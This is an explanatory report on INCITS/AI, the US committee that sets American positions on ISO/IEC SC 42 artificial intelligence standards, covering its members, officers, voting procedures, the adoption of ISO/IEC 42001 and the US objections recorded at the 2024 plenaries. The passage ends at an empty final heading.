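# INCITS/AI: the US committee that votes on ISO/IEC artificial intelligence standards

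## What the committee is and who belongs to it

INCITS/AI is the committee in which companies, government agencies and universities work out the United States' position on international standards for artificial intelligence. It is part of the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), a private standards developer in Washington, D.C., run by the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association of technology companies. The international standards come from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

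A standard, in this sense, is a document in which interested parties set down common terms, a method or a list of requirements. Organisations follow it voluntarily, sometimes because a customer asks for it, and it gains legal force only if a government writes it into a rule. SC 42's ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes by which an organisation governs its AI. Other SC 42 documents contain no requirements, such as ISO/IEC TR 24028, a technical report that gives an overview of trustworthiness in AI.

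Standards take years to write, and countries vote on them at several stages. Each country votes through its national body, the one organisation that represents it in ISO or the IEC. A new project ballot decides whether work should start. A working group led by a convenor then drafts the text, and an editor maintains the document. Late in the process, the national bodies vote on a draft international standard (DIS) and then, in many cases, on a final draft (FDIS). For example, in April 2019 the subcommittee SC 42 scheduled ISO/IEC 38507, on the governance implications of using AI, for a first committee draft in April 2020, a DIS in November 2020, an FDIS in August 2021 and publication in November 2021 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The standard came out in 2022. Once an international standard is published, a country can approve the text, word for word, as its own standard. In the United States this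 is called national adoption, and it produces an American National Standard.

### From a company's expert to the US vote

INCITS/AI is the US Technical Advisory Group (US TAG) for SC 42, which means that it decides the US position on SC 42's work. The US vote belongs to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit body that represents the country in ISO and, through the US National Committee, in the IEC. Companies and their engineers have no vote in SC 42, but an American company can join INCITS/AI, where its engineers can argue against a clause in an SC 42 draft. ANSI's *U.S. Participation in ISO Activities* (October 2025) lists INCITS as administrator of the US group for SC 42 and the United States as a participating member.

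SC 42 reports to JTC 1, the joint committee on information technology. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC Joint Technical Committee (JTC) 1, Information Technology*, JTC 1 and its 22 subcommittees have published more than 3,200 standards, and JTC 1 has 35 participating national bodies and 65 observers. INCITS's Executive Board is the US TAG for JTC 1, as INCITS/AI is for SC 42.

In a November 2020 recruiting notice, INCITS said the committee held monthly virtual meetings and had standing ad hoc groups for technical discussion. Members' involvement could range from monitoring the work to writing comments on drafts. All members were also eligible to attend SC 42's international meetings, so an expert who had argued a point in INCITS/AI could raise it again there as a US delegate.

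### Three American roles in SC 42

US organisations and individuals appear in SC 42 in three capacities, and news reports can easily blur them.

INCITS/AI argues the American case. In the 2020 notice INCITS wrote that the committee "represents US interests in the development of international standards".

ANSI holds the US membership in SC 42 and also runs its secretariat, the office that administers the subcommittee for all its member countries. Heather Benko, an ANSI employee, is SC 42's committee manager.

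Wael William Diab has chaired SC 42 since 2017, and ISO lists his term as ending at the end of 2027. He is a vice president at Futurewei Technologies, the US research arm of the Chinese company Huawei, and in January 2018 he was a senior director at Huawei. JTC 1 lists the United States as his national body. More than 50 national bodies now participate in SC 42, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026).

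The United States has only one vote, even though it holds both the chair and the secretariat. Diab and Benko do not speak for the United States, and its ballots do not show what either of them thinks.

### How the committee came about

JTC 1 took up big data before AI. By January 2015 it had a big data working group, WG 9, "under U.S. leadership" (ANSI, *ISO/IEC JTC 1 Forms Two Working Groups on Big Data*, 2015), and INCITS was assembling a US TAG for it.

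At a plenary meeting in Vladivostok in 2017, JTC 1 passed a resolution that created SC 42 and named Diab as chair. The boards that oversee technical work at ISO and the IEC considered the proposal that November. On 16 January 2018, ANSI published a call for American experts and directed volunteers to INCITS, which set up INCITS/AI that year.

SC 42 first met in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018. Delegates endorsed moving the big data work from WG 9 to SC 42. They also asked ISO's technical board to lift the exclusion of "societal concerns" from the subcommittee's programme. ISO dates SC 42 to 2017, but the two boards finished ratifying it only after the Beijing meeting.

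INCITS/AI received its current official name, INCITS/Artificial Intelligence, in January 2022. INCITS's *Groups* records that INCITS gave many of its committees plain subject names that month, so the change was not specific to AI. The biometrics committee, for example, was previously called M1.

The committee's chair, Rohit Israni, wrote in his July 2024 slides, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Standards*, that US stakeholders "led the formation" of SC 42 (Israni, 2024). A fair amount of evidence supports this. ANSI held the secretariat of JTC 1 when the subcommittee was created, and in January 2018 Phil Wennblom of Intel chaired JTC 1 on behalf of the United States. The founding resolution named an American chair for SC 42, and ANSI supplied the manager. At SC 42's second meeting, in Sunnyvale, California, in October 2018, Americans became editors of two of the four newly approved projects,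 one on bias and one on trustworthiness.

All of this concerns who held which post. JTC 1's published history does not name the country that proposed SC 42 or those that backed the idea, so that part of the claim rests on Israni's word. Americans also did not keep their early share of editor posts. None of SC 42's eleven editor reappointments in October 2020 went to an American.

### What INCITS/AI covers

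SC 42 does its drafting in working groups (WGs) and in joint working groups (JWGs) shared with other committees. In June 2026, INCITS's *JTC 1 and ISO Entities/U.S. Technical Advisory Groups* assigned all of them, and a joint advisory group (JAG), to INCITS/AI. The last column below comes from JTC 1's officer list of November 2024. For the joint groups, it gives the convenor from SC 42's side.

| Group | Subject | Partner committee | Convenor's country |
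|---|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundational standards | None | Canada |
| WG 2 | Data | None | United States |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | None | Ireland |
| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | None | Japan |
| WG 5 | Computational approaches and characteristics | None | China |
| JWG 2 | Testing of AI systems | Software and systems engineering (SC 7) | United Kingdom |
| JWG 3 | AI in health informatics | Health informatics (TC 215) | Japan |
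| JWG 4 | Functional safety and AI systems | Industrial process control (IEC SC 65A) | Italy |
| JWG 5 | Natural language processing | Language and terminology (TC 37) | France |
| JWG 6 | Schemes for checking that AI systems conform to standards | Conformity assessment (CASCO) | Switzerland |
| JWG 7 | Artificial intelligence | Financial services (TC 68) | Not listed |
| JAG | AI and sustainability | IT and data centre sustainability (SC 39) | Not listed |

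WG 2 is the only working group with an American convenor, David Boyd. Wo Chang of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, convened it before him. The group grew out of WG 9, JTC 1's big data group, and was called "Big Data" when it began under SC 42. In April 2020, SC 42 widened its scope to cover all data related to AI.

WG 2 also used to have its own US committee. In April 2024, INCITS's *BIGDATA* still described a Big Data Task Group as the US TAG for WG 2, but left the spaces for its officers and participants blank. The June 2026 listing has no such group and puts WG 2 under INCITS/AI with everything else. INCITS/AI either took over the work between those dates or was already doing it while the old page stayed up.

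### Officers

The fullest recent list of officers is in INCITS's *AI*, the committee's own web page, as it stood in November 2025:

| Post | Holder | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Rohit Israni | CertientAI |
| Vice chair | Lenora Zimmerman | Google |
| Secretary | Michael Thieme | Accenture |
| International representative | John Calhoon | Microsoft |

Israni has been an officer for most of the committee's existence. O'Reilly's conference biography, *Rohit Israni*, lists him as vice chair in 2019, when he worked at Intel, and he was chair by November 2020. He later left Intel and founded CertientAI. SMPTE's 2025 biography, *Rohit Israni*, also lists him as SC 42's liaison with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and with MLCommons, a consortium that writes AI benchmarks.

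He was still chair in the summer of 2026. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), from 16 June, lists him as chair of INCITS/Artificial Intelligence. Six days later, a notice from ANSI (2026) called him chair of "AI Standards US (INCITS)", as did its account of a conference at the end of July (ANSI, 2026). INCITS kept the official name in its own June listing, so the committee probably wasn't renamed a second time. The record of the other three officers ends in November 2025.

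### Members

Non-members cannot read the committee's 2024 annual report, but INCITS did publish the participants' names. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*, in a copy from April 2024, lists 42. INCITS gave only the names, and this report groups the organisations by their main business.

| Kind | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| US technology companies | 13 | Adobe, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Dropbox, HireLogic, HP, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Xperi |
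| Other US industry and services | 6 | Accenture, John Deere, Kaiser Permanente, Lockheed Martin, Parsons, Visa |
| Foreign organisations and their US arms | 6 | Futurewei, Hitachi Vantara, Industrial Technology Research Institute, Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, Nokia of America, Philips |
| Federal bodies | 5 | NIST, Food and Drug Administration, National Security Agency, Department of Homeland Security, Department of State |
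| Small firms, institutes and individuals | 6 | Benraouane, CertientAI, Chappell, Farance, HISDI, PHI Institute |
| Standards, testing and trade bodies | 3 | ANSI, Consumer Technology Association, Underwriters Laboratories |
| Universities | 2 | George Mason, San Jose State |
| Non-profit concerned with AI risk | 1 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative |

American technology companies are the largest group, at a little under a third of the names. Most of them sell chips, cloud computing or software to other businesses. The companies outside the technology sector are mainly users of AI: a tractor maker, a health system, a payments network and a defence contractor. Accenture, a consultancy incorporated in Ireland, could equally go in the foreign row.

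Five of the listed members, or about one in eight, are government bodies. They include a drug regulator, an intelligence agency and the diplomatic service. In his slides, Israni also named NIST, the Food and Drug Administration, the National Security Agency and the Department of Defense as active participants in SC 42. NIST's work with the committee goes well beyond membership and is covered in a separate section below.

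Foreign ownership evidently doesn't prevent an organization from joining the American committee. Futurewei belongs to a Chinese group, Nokia of America belongs to a Finnish one, and the Industrial Technology Research Institute is Taiwanese. Foreign ownership has caused INCITS some legal concern. In May 2019, after the US government restricted exports to a number of foreign companies by adding them to its Entity List, INCITS told the members of its Fibre Channel committees, which work on a data storage technology, that one INCITS member was a US subsidiary of the newly listed companies. It said that its lawyers were studying the consequences and that each member would have to judge its own compliance. INCITS did not name the subsidiary in that passage, and the notice did not concern AI.

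The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative is the only member on the list whose main concern is severe risk from AI. One of its analysts, Anthony Barrett, also works with the University of California, Berkeley. His talk at an ANSI event, *Future Proof?* (Barrett, 2023), dealt with risk-management standards for general-purpose AI. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy announced a $713,000 grant to the Initiative for AI risk-management frameworks and the analysis of AI standards (*Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative AI Risk Management Frameworks*, 2024). The grant shows that a small organisation can find money for this kind of work. INCITS lists member organisations but not their representatives, so it is not public whether Barrett or somebody else sits on INCITS/AI for the Initiative.

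Google is missing from the 42 names, but a Google employee was vice chair by November 2025. Google may have joined after April 2024, or the list may have been incomplete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are also missing, but that doesn't prove they are not involved. INCITS's public pages don't show whether any of the three takes part today.

The leading AI developers are indirectly linked to a new INCITS project through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In June 2026 ANSI invited experts to join the project, INCITS 594202x, a framework for managing risks unique to frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems. ANSI's announcement quoted Israni alongside the forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, so the forum has a visible interest in the project. But belonging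 to the forum does not make a company a member of INCITS/AI, and ANSI did not say which companies had signed up to write the text.

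## How a US position is decided and carried to SC 42

An organisation that wants a say in the US vote on an SC 42 draft must join INCITS/AI, attend regularly and win enough support for a two-thirds vote. The detailed rules and the figures below come from the July 2021 edition of *Organization, Policies and Procedures* (INCITS, 2021), the rulebook for all INCITS technical committees. INCITS took comments on a revised draft until 2 January 2026, so some of the figures may have changed. ANSI's *International Procedures* (2025) sets broader conditions for every US TAG.

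### Joining, paying and keeping a vote

Membership is open to any "U.S. National Interested Party" that the work directly and materially affects. The term covers organisations domiciled in the United States, US branches of foreign companies, government bodies at any level, and individual citizens and permanent residents. A company with no US presence therefore can't vote. The INCITS rules are less clear on whether it may join the discussion of US positions, since one clause lets all parties do so and another bars foreign organisations from US TAG activities altogether. ANSI also excludes employees of other countries' national bodies and expects them to work through those bodies.

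A newcomer attends its first meeting without a vote. It gains one after it signs the membership agreement, pays its fee and attends one of the next two meetings. A member that misses two of three successive meetings gets a written warning. If nobody represents it at the next meeting, it becomes an advisory member, which pays a fee, reads the documents and takes part in meetings but does not vote. The same happens to a member that ignores two of three letter ballots, which are written votes held over a fixed period, and then ignores the next. If INCITS/AI still meets monthly, as it did in 2020, a member could lose its vote in about three months.

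Each organisation has one vote, however many people it sends. INCITS adds some special rules:

- Each separate government agency has its own vote. The Department of Defense may hold up to four on one committee, through unrelated parts such as the Army and the Navy.
- A university has one vote if it has its own governing body, such as a board of regents.
- A consortium or standards body has one vote, and its representative may work for a company that already has a vote of its own.
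- A consultant must declare that no existing voting member, and no organisation barred from membership, is paying for the consultant's participation.

INCITS's membership rule for its Executive Board treats companies under common majority ownership as a single member. The rule is written only for that board, so it does not settle whether two subsidiaries of one parent could each vote in INCITS/AI.

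Public records give only a rough idea of what membership costs. For 2008, INCITS charged each organisation $1,200 for a technical committee (INCITS, 2007). More recently, NIST paid $50,800 for its 2026 membership, according to federal purchasing data in Federal Compass' *INCITS 2026 Annual Standards Organization Membership*. NIST did not break that sum down, but its June 2026 purchasing notice for 2027, *International Committee for Informational Technology Standards (INCITS) Membership*, lists a seat on the Executive Board, nine technical committees including INCITS/AI, two steering committees, and contributions towards hosting international meetings. A member that joins only INCITS/AI presumably pays far less.

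An organisation that cannot afford the fee may ask for a full or partial waiver. INCITS's secretariat makes a recommendation and the president of ITI decides. Both treat the request as confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many organisations have asked or how many ITI has turned down.

One of the two steering committees on NIST's list is for SC 42. INCITS uses steering committees to fund the secretariats of new international groups when the United States offers to run them. At least three members must join, and together they cover the secretariat's annual cost for three years. In return, they nominate the American candidate to chair the new group and, if the US TAG is also new, the TAG's chair. The Executive Board must ratify both choices. Each funder has one vote regardless of how much it pays, and the US TAG still decides US positions. NIST's planned purchase suggests that the SC 42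 steering committee still exists, well after the first three years. NIST did not name the other funders or the amount, and it is unclear whether the committee still nominates anyone.

### One draft, step by step

When SC 42 puts a draft international standard to a vote, ANSI receives the text in the United States and sends it to INCITS's secretariat, which is staffed by ITI. The secretariat distributes it to INCITS/AI.

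The chair can ask an ad hoc group of members to review the draft and collect comments. The group may work for up to 180 days, or longer with the Executive Board's approval. It keeps fewer formal records than the full committee and reports back to it. The comments become US comments only if the full committee adopts them.

Members should receive the papers two weeks before they decide. If the papers arrive later, any voting member at the meeting can object, which moves the decision to a letter ballot or the next meeting. INCITS suspends this right when the delay would make the United States miss an international deadline.

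INCITS/AI then votes, either at a meeting or by letter ballot, which normally lasts 14 days. A member that votes no must give reasons and, if possible, wording that would change its vote. A member that abstains must also give reasons. INCITS does not allow proxies, but an absent member may send the chair a written vote before the meeting reaches the item. The quorum is one-third of the voting members, with a minimum of four.

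Most decisions about SC 42 documents need yes votes from at least two-thirds of the members voting yes or no, and from a majority of the whole voting membership, including absent members. A meeting can therefore have a quorum but too few members to approve such a decision.

INCITS/AI must also make a "concerted effort" to settle differences, including those with other US committees that have commented. It sends any unresolved comments to the Executive Board with its recommendation.

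For a DIS, the committee only recommends a vote, which the Executive Board, as the US TAG for JTC 1, must approve under the same two-thirds rule. In November 2025, INCITS's *EB* listed Laura Lindsay of Microsoft as the Board's chair and Anish Karmarkar of Amazon Web Services as vice chair. If a Board member votes no, the Board normally holds a resolution meeting within three to five days of the ballot's close. Participants can approve minor changes at the meeting if the ballot has otherwise passed, but a substantive change may need a new ballot. INCITS then sends the agreed position to ANSI, which submits it as the US vote.

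The Board's part differs from one kind of document to another:

| Matter | INCITS/AI | Executive Board |
|---|---|---|
| New project ballot in SC 42 | Decides by two-thirds | Receives a copy and may object |
| New project proposed by the United States | Submits the proposal | Must approve by two-thirds, unless the proposal builds on an existing INCITS project |
| Committee draft, an earlier stage than the DIS | Decides by two-thirds | Does not vote |
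| DIS | Recommends by two-thirds | Must approve by two-thirds |
| FDIS | Recommends by two-thirds, or resubmits its DIS position | Must approve by two-thirds |
| Delegation to an SC 42 plenary | Decides by simple majority | Does not normally vote |

At the FDIS stage, if the US position has not changed in substance since the DIS, the chair or the international representative of INCITS/AI may send the old position to the Board without asking the members again.

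### An invented ballot

The numbers in this example are invented. INCITS/AI has 36 voting members and must recommend whether the United States should approve a DIS. Twenty of them attend the meeting, which exceeds the quorum of 12. Thirteen vote yes, five vote no and two abstain. The motion fails because it needs 19 yes votes, a majority of the membership, even though it received 72% of the 18 yes and no votes.

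The chair then opens a 14-day letter ballot. This time 21 members vote yes, six vote no, three abstain and six do not reply. The 21 yes votes are more than 19 and make up 78% of the 27 yes and no votes, so the recommendation passes and goes to the Executive Board. The Board, which has 20 members in this example, votes 14 to 2 in favour, with four abstentions. This result passes both tests, but the two no votes still lead to a resolution meeting before INCITS sends the position to ANSI.

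If three of the 21 supporters in the letter ballot had abstained, the result would have been 18 to 6. The motion would have failed despite 75% support, because 18 is not more than half of 36. An abstention or an unreturned ballot therefore has the same effect as a no vote on the second test. A recommendation to reject the draft also needs two-thirds, so a minority of just over a third can keep the committee from recommending either approval or rejection.

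### Delegates and experts

Americans attend SC 42 plenary meetings as delegates of the United States. INCITS/AI approves the delegates by majority vote, and they are usually representatives of its voting and advisory members. The committee can also invite an outside expert, who needs the Executive Board's permission to attend a second meeting.

The chair of INCITS/AI appoints a head of delegation, who is the chief spokesperson. Anyone who chairs or convenes an international group may not head the US delegation to that group or its parent. This rules out Diab and David Boyd, the American convenor of SC 42's working group on data, as head of the delegation to SC 42.

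INCITS requires delegates to attend the delegation's private meetings and to support every official US position at the plenary, even if their own companies opposed it in committee. Under ANSI's rules, the US TAG decides the position on each agenda item and tells the delegation how flexible it may be. The head of delegation has four weeks after the meeting to file a report, which goes to the Executive Board and ANSI.

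Working groups, by contrast, have no national delegations. The United States nominates experts, who contribute in their own names. An expert may send a proposal straight to the working group without asking INCITS/AI, but must label it "Individual Expert Contribution". Non-members may also serve as experts, for a single period of up to six months. An American who serves as project editor, however, must represent a voting member of the US TAG throughout.

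A company's engineer can propose a clause in a working group without winning any votes in INCITS/AI. By the time the committee votes on the draft, the clause may already be in it. The committee can then ask for the clause to be removed, but only if two-thirds agree.

### What one US vote can block

The US vote is one of more than 50 in SC 42. The ISO/IEC Directives, the common procedural rules of the two organisations, set these thresholds:

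| Ballot | Needed to pass | Usual length |
|---|---|---|
| New project | Two-thirds of the participating members voting, and at least five that commit to taking an active part | 12 weeks |
| DIS | Two-thirds of the participating members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes negative | 12 weeks |
| FDIS | Same as for a DIS | 8 weeks |

Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical reasons in the DIS and FDIS ballots. "All votes" includes votes from outside the subcommittee because, as ANSI notes, every ISO member body may vote on a DIS or FDIS.

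In another invented case, 32 participating members and four other countries vote yes or no on a DIS. If ten participating members vote no, the draft still has the support of 22 of the 32, just over two-thirds, but it fails because ten is more than a quarter of all 36 votes. The United States would need nine other countries to vote no with it to stop the draft, and ten to stop a new project on which the same 32 participating members voted.

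The United States can't block anything alone unless the other countries' votes are split almost exactly at the threshold. It also can't start a project without broad support and at least four other countries willing to do the work. A negative vote is still useful because drafters can learn from the attached reasons what would win American approval. INCITS can use its expedited procedure to adopt an international standard only if the United States voted for it.

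### Industry influence and closed records

Microsoft and San Jose State University each have one vote in INCITS/AI if they keep up their attendance. The formal rules don't favour large companies, though the main complaint about a system like this is that it does. The work is spread over monthly meetings, ad hoc groups, letter ballots and SC 42's own working groups, and an Executive Board that members must join separately makes the final decisions on a DIS. A large company can assign different people to each of these, but a small non-profit may have one person for all of them, and a fee waiver doesn't give that person more time.

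The voting rules only slightly limit what the technology companies can do as a group. US technology companies made up 13 of the 42 names on INCITS's list of April 2024. The list did not separate voting members from advisory ones, so the counts below assume that all 42 could vote. If every member voted yes or no, blocking a position would take 15 noes, two more than the companies have. If four others abstained or failed to vote, 13 noes would be enough. To pass a position of their own, the companies would need the votes of at least nine other members. They also compete with one another, and no public record shows that they vote together.

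ANSI makes openness and balance a condition of accreditation for every US TAG, and it may audit them. INCITS's own balance rule covers the Executive Board, where no single category of interest should normally hold a majority. But INCITS counts makers of hardware, makers of software and makers of both as three separate categories, so technology producers could hold most of the seats without breaking the rule. INCITS tests for dominance by one interest only if an affected party complains in writing.

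A different worry is that ITI runs the secretariat for a process that is supposed to represent the whole country, while also lobbying on AI policy for its member companies. INCITS describes ITI as promoting "the global competitiveness of leading technology companies". As secretariat, ITI has no vote on US positions, but it distributes documents, can shorten or extend a letter ballot, and decides on fee waivers. These procedural powers could matter in a close case, but there is no public evidence that ITI has used them to favour a policy position on AI.

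NIST takes a more favourable view of the arrangement. In its June 2026 notice, it justified paying for membership partly on the ground that standardisation through INCITS "balances the interests of all stakeholders". NIST is a well-informed participant, but it wrote the notice to explain why it was buying from ITI without competition, and it offered no figures.

Outsiders have little evidence to check such a judgement against. INCITS lets its committees publish their membership by organisation, their programme of work, and their meeting notices and agendas without the attached documents. Normally only members can see minutes, comments and ballot results. A committee can open most of its other papers by a two-thirds vote, but the 2021 rules exempt documents on international positions, so INCITS/AI could not use such a vote to publish its arguments for a US vote. The public therefore can't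 see which companies supported a position, how often small members lose, or how many members give up their vote through absence.

ANSI has pushed for somewhat more openness about who takes part in US TAGs, through two measures that do not cover ballots. It requires TAG administrators to give the roster, with each member's affiliation and category of interest, to any interested party who asks. In a compliance form for TAGs, ANSI (2025) also began asking for the address of a public web page about each group's work, hoping to attract new participants.

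A member that thinks the committee broke its rules can appeal, but INCITS hears only procedural appeals, not technical ones. Its appeals clause refers to American National Standards rather than US votes on international drafts, although ANSI requires every US TAG administrator to have a way of hearing complaints about the TAG's actions. An appeal under the INCITS procedure starts with a written complaint within 15 days of the disputed action. The secretariat has 30 days to reply, a hearing follows within 45 days of that reply, and the panel has another 30 days to decide. The appellant picks one of the three panel members, the secretariat picks another, and the two sides agree on the third.

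Together, these limits allow 105 days from complaint to decision, while a DIS ballot normally lasts 84. Under INCITS's ordinary timetable, a member could therefore win its appeal after the United States had already voted. ANSI's model rules provide a faster process when a deadline is near, but they do not automatically halt the vote, and they bind only the groups accredited under them.

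## What the US has supported and opposed

INCITS does not publish US ballots, so outsiders learn about US positions mainly from the international standards INCITS later adopts and the objections SC 42 recorded at two meetings in 2024. ISO/IEC 42001 has the fullest public history of the adopted standards.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 sets up an AI management system, runs it, checks whether it works and keeps improving it. ANSI's *Using AI Responsibly* (2023) calls this a "Plan-Do-Check-Act" approach. The standard is for organisations of any size that provide or use AI, so both a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool and the company that built it can apply the standard. It doesn't set minimum levels of accuracy or safety for particular models.

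The standard matters commercially because an organisation can be certified against it. An independent body audits the management system and, if the system meets the requirements, issues a certificate that the organisation can show to customers and regulators. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, so a buyer still needs other evidence about the product.

In the United States, ANAB, ANSI's accreditation arm, checks certification bodies. It opened a programme for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2024, and ANSI later counted 15 certification bodies that had applied. The programme started about 18 months before SC 42 published its own rules for such bodies, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), these rules add AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems.

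### Did the United States lead the work?

SC 42 set up an advisory group on a management system standard in October 2019, according to meeting summaries from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). SC 42 approved a justification study in April 2020 and a project plan that October, and gave the drafting to WG 1, the working group on foundational standards. Paul Cotton of Canada convened WG 1 from its start until the end of 2024.

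Countries voted on the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), from 6 October to 1 December 2023. Its catalogue entry gives 17 December 2023 as the publication date, nearly four months after the due date listed there.

On 27 December, ANSI announced the standard with a headline that included "U.S. Leads Efforts to Develop ISO/IEC 42001". To support this, the article cites ANSI's role as secretariat of JTC 1, the parent committee, and quotes SC 42's American chair, Wael William Diab. ANSI also ran SC 42's secretariat, and the United States did a large share of the administrative work.

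No public evidence shows that the US led the writing of ISO/IEC 42001. The US ballot on the final draft is not public, and neither are the comments that INCITS/AI sent on earlier drafts. JTC 1's published history does not name the standard's editor, and the convenor of the group that drafted it was Canadian. American experts may well have written much of the text, but nobody outside the process can check. ANSI also had a commercial reason to promote the standard, which the same article advertises for sale in ANSI's web store.

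Even when ballot totals become public, they usually don't show how each country voted. *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (Filip, 2024) gives the result of an SC 42 vote on whether to launch a new project ballot on managing the risks of generative AI. Twenty-three members voted yes, six voted no and 11 abstained. The report does not name them, so the United States could be in any of the three groups.

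### Adoption as an American standard

INCITS moved quickly to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 in the US. It filed a notice on 19 January 2024, a month after the standard was published, and held a public review from 15 March to 14 May. It also promoted the standard through a three-hour online workshop on 7 March, *Unlocking the Power of AI Management Systems* (2024), which taught organisations how to use it. Rohit Israni, the chair of INCITS/AI, gave the welcome.

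The adoption succeeded, and the US edition is INCITS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (2024). The web store entry for INCITS's *Information Technology* (2024) describes it as an identical national adoption. A reseller's entry for the same document, ANSI's *Information Technology* (2024), gives 29 July 2024 as the publication date, though ANSI may have formally approved it earlier.

INCITS/AI does not make the final decision on adoptions. In a call for members, ANSI's *Standards Action* (2024) identifies the INCITS Executive Board as the consensus body, the group whose vote must show agreement on a proposed American standard. Either ANSI's Board of Standards Review or a developer that ANSI has authorised to approve its own standards then gives final approval.

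INCITS's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 does not show how the United States voted in the 2023 ballot. INCITS's expedited procedure requires a US yes vote, but the catalogue entries do not state which procedure it used for this standard.

The main effect of US adoption is that a contract or regulation can now cite ISO/IEC 42001 as an American National Standard. The text stayed the same, so an organisation that already met the standard had nothing to revise. People who commented during the public review could argue against adoption, but they could not get a clause rewritten, because the American text would then no longer have been identical to the international one. Certification did not depend on adoption, since ANAB had opened its programme six months before the US edition appeared.

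Other countries adopted the same text at different times. Standards Australia (2024) announced its adoption on 16 February 2024, more than five months before the US edition came out. Slovenia published the European edition of the ISO/IEC text only in May 2026.

At least two other SC 42 standards followed the same route in 2024. ISO/IEC 5338 sets out processes for the life cycle of an AI system, and ISO/IEC 5339 gives guidance on developing and applying AI. INCITS put both out for comment from 19 April to 18 June, in the same notice as an amendment on fingerprint data and a standard on accessible office equipment (*Public review register*, 2024). The Information Technology Industry Council (2024) published the US edition of ISO/IEC 5339 on 9 September 2024. The US edition of ISO/IEC 5338, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2024), has the same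 date.

### Objections in Seoul and Versailles

The resolutions from SC 42's plenary meetings are more direct evidence, because they list the countries that objected or abstained. Decisions with no countries listed were unanimous. American delegates must follow the positions set by INCITS/AI, so a US objection in the resolutions is an official US position. The resolutions from two meetings, Seoul in April 2024 and Versailles in October 2024, are on the website of the Bureau of Indian Standards, India's national body.

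SC 42 passed 34 resolutions in Seoul. The United States was the only country to object to any of them. It objected to Resolution 326 in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), which launched a second new-project ballot on guidance for lightweight AI systems, designed to run on limited computing resources. SC 42 had registered the subject as preliminary work a year earlier. The proposed editor was Young-Im Cho of Korea.

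There was more disagreement in Versailles. The list in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) also has 34 resolutions, and countries objected to nine of them. The United States objected to four. Each of the four launched a 12-week ballot on a new project:

| Resolution | Proposed project | Editor's country | Other objectors | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
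| 351 | Framework for describing machine learning models | China | United Kingdom | Australia, Austria, Brazil, France, Korea, Luxembourg, Sweden |
| 352 | De-identification of training data, meaning the removal of details that identify people | India | None | Brazil |
| 354 | Reliability assessment of AI systems | India | Australia, United Kingdom | Brazil, Germany, Luxembourg |
| 360 | Quality of the data that generative AI produces | India | Australia, Germany, United Kingdom | Austria, Brazil, Luxembourg, Switzerland |

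All five proposals went to a ballot despite the American objections, and at least three appear to have become projects. Lightweight AI was already a project by the Versailles meeting, where SC 42 adjusted the project's scope. Canada and Germany abstained on that change, and the United States did not object. In September 2025, SC 42's business plan still listed the project, ISO/IEC TS 42111, as current work. The plan also listed model description and generative AI output quality among the new areas added during the previous year.

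The other two proposals are harder to trace. The plan doesn't mention de-identification, which could mean that the proposal failed or that a summary left it out. The plan lists "resilience assessment" as new work, but not reliability assessment. These may be the same project under different titles, or separate projects.

SC 42 recorded no reasons for any of the objections, so the lists can't show whether the United States disliked the subject, the draft or the timing. They do show where the disagreement arose. Every American objection in the two lists was to the launch of a new project ballot. SC 42 launched ten such ballots at the two meetings, and the United States opposed half of them. It did not object to the other five:

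- a standard for measuring the performance of AI on tasks such as classification
- AI terminology for healthcare
- the measurement of uncertainty in AI systems
- a template for documenting ethical implications
- a framework for teams of humans and machines

The United States had also accepted earlier preliminary work on some of the same subjects. In Seoul, SC 42 unanimously registered preliminary work on de-identification and on reliability, with the same two Indian editors. Preliminary work lets experts develop an idea before countries decide whether to make it a project, so accepting it is a smaller commitment than backing a standard. Experts in the trustworthiness group held five calls between the two meetings to prepare the reliability proposal, and Filip reported good progress on the form. The United States then opposed the proposal in the October ballot.

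Of the five proposals the United States opposed, three had an Indian editor, one had a Korean editor and one had a Chinese editor. That isn't enough to infer a policy towards any of those countries. The United States did not object to the ethics template, which had a proposed editor from Korea, or to the performance standard, which had a Chinese co-editor.

The United Kingdom objected more often than the United States at Versailles. It objected six times, including to three of the four ballots that the United States opposed. It also objected to the ethics template and to extra time for two existing projects.

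The United States does not always support proposals for groups with an American convenor. At Versailles it opposed three meant for WG 2, the data group that David Boyd convenes, including two that the group itself had recommended.

After objecting to a ballot on any of these projects, the United States could still have voted for the project during the 12 weeks that followed, perhaps after a revision, but those votes are not public. The two lists also cover only one year. SC 42 has since met in Delhi, and it had scheduled further plenaries for October 2025, April 2026 and October 2026.

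### What the United States went along with

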